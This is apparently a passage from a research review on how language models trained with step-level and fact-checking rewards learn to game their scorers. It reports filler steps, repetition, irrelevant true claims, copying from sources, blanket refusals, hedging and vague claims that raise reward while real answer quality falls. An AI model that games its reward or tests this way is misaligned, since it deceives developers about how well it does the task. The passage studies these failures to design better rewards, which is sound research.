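Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw the same thing happen faster. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the lowest step score as its only reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." They call this "vacuous safety". AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so almost any real attempt would contain a wrong step.

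A second run used a different process reward model, which estimates the chance of success, and took the score of the last step as the reward instead. This time the model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning, and its reward passed 0.8 while accuracy never got above 4%. Rewording solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics lowered the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The average had been 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

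Cheng and colleagues describe two more failures, both involving long text. Their software split solutions into steps at blank lines. In one version, they compared each step's reward with the average step reward of other solutions to the same problem, which put solutions with more steps at a disadvantage. The model stopped using blank lines and wrote very long solutions that counted as a single step.

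The other failure occurred in a run that combined correctness rewards with process rewards at double strength. Training was stable until update 361, when some long, highly repetitive solutions began to end in the right answer and so earned the correctness reward. Within five updates, repetition took over and accuracy collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried using a measure of repeated text to mark such solutions wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

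### Defences since then

Step scores remain useful for choosing among finished solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the advantage of step scores is "less clear" in reinforcement learning, because whole-answer rewards sometimes do better and models can exploit noisy step scores. Newer training methods therefore limit the reward for each step or penalize filler directly.

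In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) give the best recent parallel to Clip. They train agents to fix software by running commands, and reward them for completing each stage of the work. A language model judges some of the stages, and an agent can mislead it by running the same test over and over. To prevent this, simple programs look for repeated or pointless commands and penalize each one. The scores for individual commands are never positive. Without the penalties, the trained agent issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained one and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties. It also solved fewer of the test problems, 49.4% instead of 56.0%. Unlike penalties for errors, these penalties target filler directly.

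*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a capped reward on a single AIME problem. Five milestones earn 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 points, and the correct answer earns 1. Later milestones are worth more to encourage the model to continue. The model also loses 0.3 points for reasoning in circles without reaching the answer because, according to the paper, models often "farm" early steps for partial credit.

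Another option is to phase out the step scores partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that, late in training, kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. Its process reward rose while its task success declined. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely avoided the problem. The average task score was then 0.568, close to the 0.559 achieved without any process reward.

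Length penalties are cruder. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that penalizing every token can lead a model to drop its reasoning altogether. It counts steps instead, treating each paragraph as a step, but a model could game that count by changing where it puts blank lines. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) varies the length penalty across steps according to how much each one raises the model's own probability of giving the correct answer. A filler step such as "Step ready" should raise that probability very little.

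It is less certain whether process reward models prefer wordy steps. *CoLD* (2025) reports that redundant phrasing tends to go with high scores, and proposes a correction. But when Tiwari and colleagues made steps wordier without changing their content, scores from the two models they tested fell slightly, by 0.01 and 0.03 on average. The choice of models may explain the conflicting results.

### From proofs to prose

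The incentives to pad an answer or to say almost nothing exist in prose too, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The blank-line trick probably has a counterpart as well. If a sentence with three errors is penalized no more than a sentence with one, a model can reduce its penalties by joining its claims into longer sentences. A checker that extracts separate claims would prevent this.

Padding also occurs in prose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two chatbot answers and write critiques of them, rewarding them for matching points that human critics had made. At first the researchers measured only how many of the human points a model covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also counts points the humans had not made. Late in long training runs, models then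 began to repeat identical critiques, and their process reward rose while they became worse at picking the better answer. The researchers fixed this by instructing the language model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

That experiment had human critiques to compare with, and a known preference between the two answers. Mathematical solutions have an even firmer standard, because all the steps serve one goal and a program can check whether the solution reached it. Cheng and colleagues needed correct answers for only a tenth of their problems to keep training stable for longer. A program could also check some factual answers, such as whether an answer about Everest names Hillary and Tenzing. But an essay on the causes of the French Revolution has no final answer to check. Its sentences may serve several purposes at once, and a general remark that is filler for one reader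 may be useful background for another. Without a correct answer, we can't measure what each sentence contributes by how much it changes the probability of reaching that answer.

Padding would also be harder to notice in an essay than in a mathematical solution. In mathematics, a step that reads "Step nothing" is obviously empty, and a drop in accuracy exposes even fluent plans that never reach a calculation. An essay can include a true, well-written sentence of little relevance that doesn't look empty or make the essay less accurate.

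In these experiments, models trained on step scores added empty steps, planned without calculating, repeated themselves or gave up on the problem, but there are no reports that they learned to hedge. Steps in a calculation offer few opportunities to write "probably", and the process reward models here learned from labels of right and wrong steps, so these results are weak evidence of how a scorer would treat a cautious claim in ordinary prose.

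## Fact-checking rewards and irrelevant, short or evasive answers

Ordinary prose usually has no final answer to check, so developers who want accurate text often reward factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise this share by getting more facts right. It can also leave out risky claims, add easy ones or decline to answer, and trained models have done all three.

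Researchers noticed the shortening first. In 2023, Roit and colleagues trained summarizers with a reward for summaries that follow from the source text. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such a reward can make summaries more consistent but less informative. FactTune and FLAME (both 2024) had a model write several answers to a prompt, ranked them by factual precision, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more precise ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* criticizes both methods for neglecting how many relevant facts an answer covers, which often leads to conservative answers. Chen and colleagues explain that removing false statements shortens an answer, so the preferred answer in a pair is usually the shorter one, and a model trained with DPO can learn to favour shortness itself.

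### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, using the reward

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

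where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term measures precision. The second rewards detail, though each extra claim adds less than the one before. The third, which Chen and colleagues call relevance, gives feedback on the whole answer.

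An early experiment shows the reason for the third term. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. If such an answer made 31 claims, all true, its first term would be 31 ÷ 32, or 0.97. A real biography with 14 correct claims out of 20 would get only 14 ÷ 21, or 0.67.

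The table gives average results on six sets of factual questions. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, so 50% means no preference.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
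| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the new facts had little to do with the question. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so the answers had not become sparse. Fine-tuning had first lowered that number to 17.5, so reinforcement learning seems to have added a good deal of material.

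The "plus one" in the denominator helps explain why. It keeps very short answers well below a perfect score, so a model no longer benefits from stating only a few safe facts.

For answers that are already long, however, the extra one in the denominator matters little. At 70% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the term by less than 0.01. If an answer has 30 correct claims out of 40, adding ten easy claims that are certain to be correct raises the term by 0.05, because they improve precision itself. This is the dilution described earlier, and it would fit both the rise in detail and the fall in the win rate.

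Adding the detail term strengthened the pattern. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, while the win rate dropped to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated both figures with general statements that were true but less relevant. The size of the effect is surprising, because the detail term contributed only about 0.04 to the reward of a typical answer.

Adding a relevance term instead of a detail term brought the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The bonus of 0.1 raises the reward about as much as four more supported claims would in an answer of 40 claims. With all three terms, the win rate stayed above 50% when the weight on detail was 0.01 but fell below 50% again when it was 0.1.

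The recovery is partly to be expected, because the relevance term rewards the model for winning a comparison with another model's answer, and the evaluation uses the same kind of comparison. Chen and colleagues reduced the overlap by using a much weaker judge in training than in evaluation, but no people rated the answers, and they don't report how many claims were irrelevant.

They also trained a model with DPO on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. It reached 67.8% precision and made slightly more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate was only 37.8%, so controlling for length didn't protect answer quality.

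### Whether trained models contain more filler

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* does count irrelevant claims. Its researchers rebuilt five published methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them with the same prompts and claim checker. The methods differ a good deal:

- FLAME ranks whole answers by factual precision and trains with DPO.
- FactAlign labels both whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, which makes it the only one of the five with sentence-level feedback in the strict sense.
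- FactGRPO is the study's name for the method of Chen and colleagues.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers, gives a smaller reward for declining, and also checks facts in the model's reasoning.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and uses PPO with a reward that depends on the estimate.

None of them was clearly better than the untrained model. Two gains in long answers were statistically significant. FactGRPO improved the combined score for precision and coverage on biographies by 0.017 when irrelevant claims were excluded, and FAITH had higher precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing.

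The researchers looked for filler by having a language model judge whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. For every method except FAITH, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. FAITH had one. In FactGRPO's biographies, the reward rose with the number of these claims. One FactGRPO model, when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named three others. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. The model described the Shaolin Temple when asked about a humorist called Shaolin, and the precision term was 0.84.

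Both answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. Including it would have changed little, because losing the comparison lowers an answer's reward by at most 0.1.

These examples show that the reward favours filler, but not that training added any, because the untrained model may include irrelevant claims just as often. The study reports claim counts before and after removing irrelevant claims. Subtracting one count from the other gives the average amount of filler in an answer, which can be compared between the trained and untrained models.

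| Model | Filler claims per biography | Share of supported claims | Filler claims per Alpaca-Fact answer | Share of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 | 12% | 4.0 | 20% |
| FLAME | 0.9 | 8% | 3.7 | 20% |
| FactAlign | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 | 20% |
| KnowRL | 1.3 | 12% | 3.9 | 19% |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 | 11% | 4.4 | 25% |

In biographies, every trained model wrote slightly less filler than the untrained one. FactGRPO had filler in 36% of its biographies, at the bottom of the range for the methods that answer at length. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information, FactGRPO wrote the most filler, 4.4 claims per answer compared with 4.0 for the untrained model. This is the only sign in the table that training on claim precision added filler, and it is weak because the gap is small and the study doesn't test it for significance.

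The relevance labels are also unreliable. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones, so the actual amount of filler could be little more than half of what the table shows.

The comparison also can't rule out that longer training would add filler. The researchers trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and updated only a small set of added weights. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit the reward. The general statements appeared in the full training run by Chen and colleagues, where precision rose by more than 20 points.

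FactAlign's results are the most relevant to sentence-level feedback, and they show no padding. Its released model and the model it started from both made about 46 claims per answer, but the trained one made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When the researchers retrained a smaller model with the same method, answers shrank from 705 words to 593, fewer answers repeated a sentence three or more times, and the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Accuracy got worse in that run because unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. Since FactAlign scores whole answers as well as sentences, these results can't show what the sentence labels contributed.

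### One-word answers and refusals

FAITH shortened biographies from an average of 274 words to 3. This happened in the supervised stage, when the model learned from the short reference answers of quiz-like datasets. The reward didn't cause it, since PPO left the length unchanged. FAITH still had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer.

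KnowRL gives a clearer case of a reward that favours evasion. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and an explicit refusal earns 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, attempting an answer earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds. On hard questions, then, the model should learn to refuse. Four of the researchers' runs did exactly that: by the last fifth of training the models refused 97–100% of the time.

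A fifth run with the same basic reward refused only 0.2% of the time. It used the lower learning rate given in the original paper and began with a fine-tuning stage that, in an earlier test, had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%. The low starting refusal rate probably mattered, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen refusals that the model sometimes produces. But another run that began with fine-tuning still collapsed at the higher learning rate.

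The researchers also tested the model KnowRL's developers released on 500 short factual questions. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain, but this measure excludes refusals. The model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and answered two correctly, down from nine.

KnowRL scores short answers, so its collapse is weak evidence about dense feedback itself. The same incentive can arise with long answers if the score counts a refusal as error-free.

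### All-or-nothing rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues encountered the problem of evasive answers in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). They trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 if every claim in a long answer was supported and 0 otherwise. They also subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward if the answer contained little information.

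That deduction is too small to offset the advantage of being brief. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is wholly correct 77% of the time and one with fifteen claims 46% of the time. Even if the shorter answer loses the full 0.2 and the longer one loses nothing, the shorter one averages 0.57 and the longer one 0.46.

The trained models wrote less. For the smaller model, claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0 on biographies and from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions about many subjects. The smaller model also declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions. Wang and colleagues describe brief or uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking in their experiments.

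Multiplying claims per answer by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer. On biographies, where only 29% of the original model's claims were correct, this number rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. On LongFact, where the original model was already 90% accurate, it fell from about 20 to 14. The shorter, more cautious answers were therefore better on biographies but left out a lot of correct information on the easier LongFact questions.

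Wang and colleagues tried two other rewards to make answers more informative. The first gave a point if a language model judged the new answer more informative than the one from before training. It didn't noticeably raise the number of claims. They suspect that the judge chose the shorter, more accurate answers because the old ones contained so many errors, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy.

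The second reward divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the old one, up to a maximum of 1. Answers became longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers, as might be expected when true and false claims earn the same credit. The detail term used by Chen and colleagues counts only supported claims, but it encouraged claims that were true and irrelevant.

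In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This slightly improved accuracy per claim but did not clearly increase the number of wholly correct answers.

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't have to make answers less informative. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used one called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A checking model compares the whole answer with documents from the web, and the answer gets 1 point if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. After training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong.

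Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the same model with a reward based on VeriScore, which extracts and checks claims one by one. The error rate in long answers fell from 61.9% of claims to 40.6%, nearly as low as the 37.5% under Binary RAR. But on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges general chat answers, the VeriScore model's win rate dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the Binary RAR model's stayed at 53.9%. The researchers found correct but irrelevant information and broad, trivially true statements in examples of the VeriScore model's answers. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same reward lowered the win rate only from 41.7% to 38.4%.

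The two rewards differ in density and in what they count as an error. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it, whereas Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions. To separate these effects, Chen, Asai and colleagues tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The model learned to write accurate statements that were less relevant, so changing what counted as an error was not enough. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a threshold of 0.5 also lowered answer quality, as did having the checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10.

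Binary RAR also failed when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, because Qwen3 avoided errors by giving very short answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Wang and colleagues had removed the drift penalty, which may be one reason their models lost more correct material.

The gains from both rewards also depend on the model. *Only Say What You Know* reports results for VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards on five sets of questions, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 60.6 to just under 60, and for Qwen3-8B it barely changed. Training the models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong lowered scores far more. Qwen3-4B's score fell to 37.9, because an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

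### Giving credit for coverage

A checklist of facts encourages a model to include specific, relevant claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compares training with and without one. To build the checklist, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and listed the important ones that were supported. Because the list contains only facts the model has already produced, training with it shouldn't push the model to guess.

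They also trained a small model to estimate whether a claim is true. When they used its average score as the only factual reward for Qwen2.5-14B, precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but coverage fell from 0.661 to 0.369. A judge preferred the trained Qwen model's answers to the original's 36.8% of the time on LongFact and 15.3% of the time on Factory, a harder set of questions.

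Rewarding only the checklist had roughly the opposite effect. The win rates were 95.0% and 81.5%, but precision on LongWiki fell slightly, to 0.424. Mixing the two rewards kept coverage at 0.681 and raised precision to 0.552, with win rates of 94.6% and 65.5%. All of these runs also had a length penalty and a small reward for general quality, so the factual reward may not be the only cause of the lost coverage.

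Counting claims worked better here than it did for Wang and colleagues. The researchers started from a fine-tuned model and trained one version on FActScore precision alone and another on precision and the number of claims. Adding the count raised coverage on LongWiki from 0.472 to 0.616 and the LongFact win rate from 29.6% to 70.3%. Precision fell from 0.647 to 0.568, still above the fine-tuned model's 0.532 before reinforcement learning. The checklist version beat the claim-counting version on all three measures, with coverage of 0.663, a win rate of 79.3% and precision of 0.597.

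### Copied and empty sentences

A model that answers from supplied documents can also avoid errors by copying from them. In October 2026 Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that the passages supported. Before training, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

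The next table shows how different versions of this training affected Qwen3.5-9B on a set of ambiguous factual questions. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
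|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Under plain GRPO, the model brought its reward close to the maximum by copying more and writing less than a fifth as much. The drift penalty stopped the extra copying, but empty sentences and refusals became more common. Penalizing copying led the model to refuse most questions. The empty sentences and refusals may overlap, because both rose sharply in the same run.

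This reward checks each sentence, but GRPO still gives every sentence in an answer the same update. Pham and colleagues calculated the updates for answers sampled before training. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would have made 75.5% of the well-supported original sentences more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model hasn't copied it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. The update for a sentence is then

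(r − m) ÷ s

where r is its credit, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the credits of all sentences sampled for that question. An empty sentence has a credit of 0, the lowest possible, so training makes it less likely whenever some other sentence earns credit. In one of their examples, an answer has one copied sentence, one empty sentence and one original, supported sentence. GRPO gives all three an update of +0.5. With the new method, the supported sentence gets +1.0 and the other two get −1.0.

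Across five sets of questions, Qwen3.5-9B trained this way wrote 109 words per answer, up from 97 before training. Its share of empty sentences fell from 27.9% to 13.3%, and its refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Across four models, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and two language-model judges rated the answers about as highly as those of the untrained models. So sentence-level feedback can reduce filler when the scoring rule gives filler no credit.

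Pham and colleagues also tested a simpler sentence reward that checks only for support. With Qwen3.5-9B, it left empty sentences at 25.7% and raised refusals to 11.8%. It increased copying in every setting. In another test, they kept the three conditions for credit but gave each answer a single update. Empty sentences then made up 18.3% of the text, compared with 13.3% for the full method. Sentence-level updates therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the untrained model remained without them.

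Because the method gives credit only for supported sentences, the trained models also declined less often when the passages didn't contain the answer and a refusal would have been right. In those cases, a judge preferred the untrained model's refusals.

Scoring an empty sentence 0 reliably discourages it only if 0 is the lowest possible score. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, then add the average to the reward for a correct final answer. If a specific claim has a probability p of being supported and is otherwise contradicted, its expected score is 2p − 1, so a neutral sentence scores better whenever p is below one half. Since Li and Ng apply these scores to the reasoning and judge the final answer only by whether it is correct, any filler this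 encouraged would appear mainly in the reasoning.

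## Why hedged and vague sentences escape penalties

The one-half cut-off in Li and Ng's scores is one case of a general threshold. Suppose a correct claim earns b points, a wrong one costs c points, and a hedged version earns h points whether or not the claim is true. If the model has a probability p of being right, the plain claim earns on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is more than h only if

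p > (c + h) ÷ (b + c)

| Scoring | b | c | h | A plain claim pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reward and penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Heavier penalty | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Small charge for hedging | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| Penalties only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With penalties only, a hedge never scores worse than the plain claim, and it scores better whenever the model is less than certain. The gain is tiny for a fact the model knows well, but no reward for stating the fact plainly offsets it. A developer may still want a high threshold, for example setting c at 3 to encourage caution in answers about drug doses.

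During training, p is the chance that the checker accepts the claim, which can be well below the chance that the claim is true. Among the hand-checked claims in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* on which the two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an obscure detail, and the search finds support for 80% of such details when they are true. The claim then passes about 72% of the time, so when c is 3, the model does better to hedge even though it is 90% sure.

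### What fact checkers do with a hedge

The value of h depends on how the checker handles a sentence like "She may have been born in 1950." It could do so in several ways, which create very different incentives.

| What the checker does | What the hedge earns | When the plain claim scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the sentence from a sum of +1 and −1 marks | 0 | Its chance of passing is above 50% |
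| Drops the sentence from a share of supported claims | The average of the other claims | Its chance of passing is above the answer's current precision |
| Accepts it as true | The full reward | Never |
| Marks it unsupported | The full penalty | It has any chance of passing |
| Removes "may have" and checks the rest | The same as the plain claim | Never, because the two score alike |

The second row matters most for factual precision. If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding a claim that has probability p of being supported changes the expected precision from 9 ÷ 10 to (9 + p) ÷ 11, which is higher only if p is above 90%. If five of the ten are supported, any p above 50% raises it. So when a checker drops hedged claims, the incentive to hedge is strongest in the most accurate answers.

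FActScore has no rule for hedges. Min and colleagues' fact-extraction model follows eight worked examples, none of which contains a hedge, so it might keep a hedge ("She may have been born in 1950") or drop it ("She was born in 1950"). If Wikipedia gives 1950, both versions should pass. If it gives no date, both should fail, since human raters are instructed to mark unverifiable facts as not supported. The verdicts are most likely to differ when Wikipedia gives another year, because a lenient verifier might accept the hedged version.

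Even a remark about missing information can count as an error. The search engine PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore's life "is not well-documented", and raters marked the statement as unsupported.

SAFE inherits the same gap. According to Song and colleagues, it reuses FActScore's extraction prompt, adding little more than a short task description, and extracts everything, including hypotheticals.

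VeriScore comes closest to having a rule, since it excludes hypotheticals. In one worked example, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and adds that the league's history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The correct extraction keeps only the quotation.

But "She may have been born in 1950" is a guess about a real event, whereas the Garnett sentence imagines one that didn't happen. The instructions don't mention hedged guesses. An extractor could reasonably drop one, keep it whole or turn it into a plain claim, and each choice would give a different h.

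Some splitting does seem to lose hedges. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on breaking up claims for fact-checking, reports that FActScore-style splitting often weakens modality, meaning words like "may" that show how certain a claim is. Its own method gave more accurate verdicts than FActScore's on all five test sets, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping such words. Song and colleagues also noticed that their cheaper extraction model sometimes missed small words, such as when it shortened a claim about "summarily laying off workers" to one about laying off workers.

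When an extractor deletes "may", the training score can penalize the model for a statement it never made. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that FActScore depends on how the text is split, and that it counts splitting errors against the model that wrote the text. Deleting every hedge has some appeal for a developer worried about evasive answers, because hedging then earns nothing extra. But this applies to honest hedges too, and the score doesn't discourage a model that already hedges too much.

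People also disagree about small words like "can" and "could." Song and colleagues asked three annotators to check the claim that parents "can" choose a child's eye color. Two accepted it. The third called it inconclusive because the search results said only that parents "could" choose it.

A metric needs a separate rule for answers in which the checker finds no claims. VeriScore gives them zero, so hedging everything would be a bad strategy under its combined score. FActScore instead leaves refusals out of a model's average, and ChatGPT refused 14% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested. This choice can change a score drastically. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that FAITH, which wrote almost nothing, had a precision of 0.101 on general requests when empty answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

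### Vague claims

A model can also reduce its risk of a penalty without hedge words, by making a vaguer claim. "She was born in the mid-twentieth century" sounds confident and is hard to get wrong. Anyone born on 12 March 1950 was also born in the mid-twentieth century, so a broader claim is always at least as likely to be true as the narrower one it replaces.

If both earn the same credit, broadening a claim raises its expected score by

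(p_vague − p_specific) × (b + c)

The gain from being vague can't be negative, so vagueness, unlike hedging, has no threshold. It raises the expected score even when the model is fairly sure of the specific version, and even when correct claims earn a large reward. The only way to change this is to give more credit for more precise claims. In the next table, a wrong claim always loses 1 point, and the chances of being right are invented.

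| Claim | Chance of being right | Average score if every correct claim earns 1 | Points for a correct claim if precision counts | Average score if precision counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 12 March 1950 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Born in 1950 | 70% | 0.4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Born in the 1950s | 90% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Born in the mid-twentieth century | 99% | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

If all correct claims earn equal credit, the vaguest one has the highest expected score. If more precise claims earn more credit, the model in this example does best by giving the year instead of the exact date, which is about what a well-informed person with the same doubts would do. If it were 80% sure of the date and 90% sure of the year, the date would have the higher expected score, 2.2 to 1.7. Setting these values is harder for other kinds of claims, which have no obvious scale from specific to vague.

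FActScore gives some credit for precision by accident. One of its examples is a sentence saying that in 1963 the astronaut Michael Collins joined the third group selected by NASA. FActScore splits this sentence into five overlapping facts, from "Collins became an astronaut" to the full statement with the year. If the year were wrong, four of the five would still pass, while a sentence saying only "Collins became an astronaut" would yield just one passing fact.

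Which sentence scores higher depends on the aggregation rule. If each pass adds a point and each fail subtracts one, the specific sentence beats the vaguer one 3 to 1 despite its error. The vaguer sentence scores higher on factual precision, 100% to 80%, and also when only penalties are summed, 0 to −1.

Song and colleagues object to overlapping facts because they let one sentence distort the score. SAFE, for example, split a single sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore instead treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, which passes only if all three parts are supported. If each part independently had a 90% chance of passing, the whole claim would pass 73% of the time, while "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA" would pass 90% of the time and count for just as much.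 Removing the overlap makes the score fairer, but it also removes the partial credit that made adding detail less risky.

Vague sentences don't always escape penalties. VeriScore rejected the claim that missiles travel through the atmosphere for most or all of their flight, because it was unclear which missiles were meant. It also rejected "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape", which is too broad to verify by search. Under FActScore, raters rejected a statement that an actor had given money to various charities, because Wikipedia didn't mention the donations.

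Grand generalities fail claim checking because no source states anything that implies them, but any page that gives the exact date supports a wider date range. Claim checking should therefore push models towards rounded dates, places and numbers more than towards grand generalities. Reward models that score vague answers higher could push in the same direction for other reasons.

### Why caveats might spread

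One caveat can cover many claims. Suppose an answer begins "The figures below are early estimates" and then gives five figures, each with a 60% chance of being right. Most readers need the warning only once. But if a checker scores each sentence separately, adding b = 1 point for a correct claim and subtracting c = 3 for a wrong one, each figure averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, or −3 in total, and the opening caveat doesn't change this. If the model instead puts "an early estimate suggests" in all five sentences, and the checker skips hedged claims, the total is 0.

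Automatic checkers largely process sentences in isolation. FActScore splits the text into sentences and sends them to the extraction model one at a time. VeriScore's extractor also receives a few neighbouring sentences, but it is instructed to use them to fill in names and other references, not to carry over qualifications. A warning one sentence earlier may therefore never reach the verifier.

Human raters can judge misleading statements better than a program that sees only one sentence, because they can read the whole text. Min and colleagues told their raters to reject misleading statements. For example, raters were to reject a statement that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced unless a later sentence added that they remarried.

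Adding context to each claim helps, but *DnDScore* (2024) points out that the claim then contains several facts. It may be unclear which one the verifier should check, and the verifier may check the same context again with every claim. A caveat copied into five claims could then gain or lose points five times. DnDScore gives the verifier both the short claim and the longer version, so that the short one identifies the fact to check.

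Caveats should therefore spread across sentences when the judge sees little beyond the sentence it is scoring. Where the reward is applied matters less. A judge that reads the whole answer before scoring each sentence could count the opening caveat in all five scores, so the model would have no reason to repeat it.

This is a prediction based on how the checkers work. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model with the same sentence-level penalties, where one copy's judge sees the whole answer and the other's sees a single sentence at a time. They would then count how often each copy repeats a caveat it has already given.

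### A penalty for hedge words

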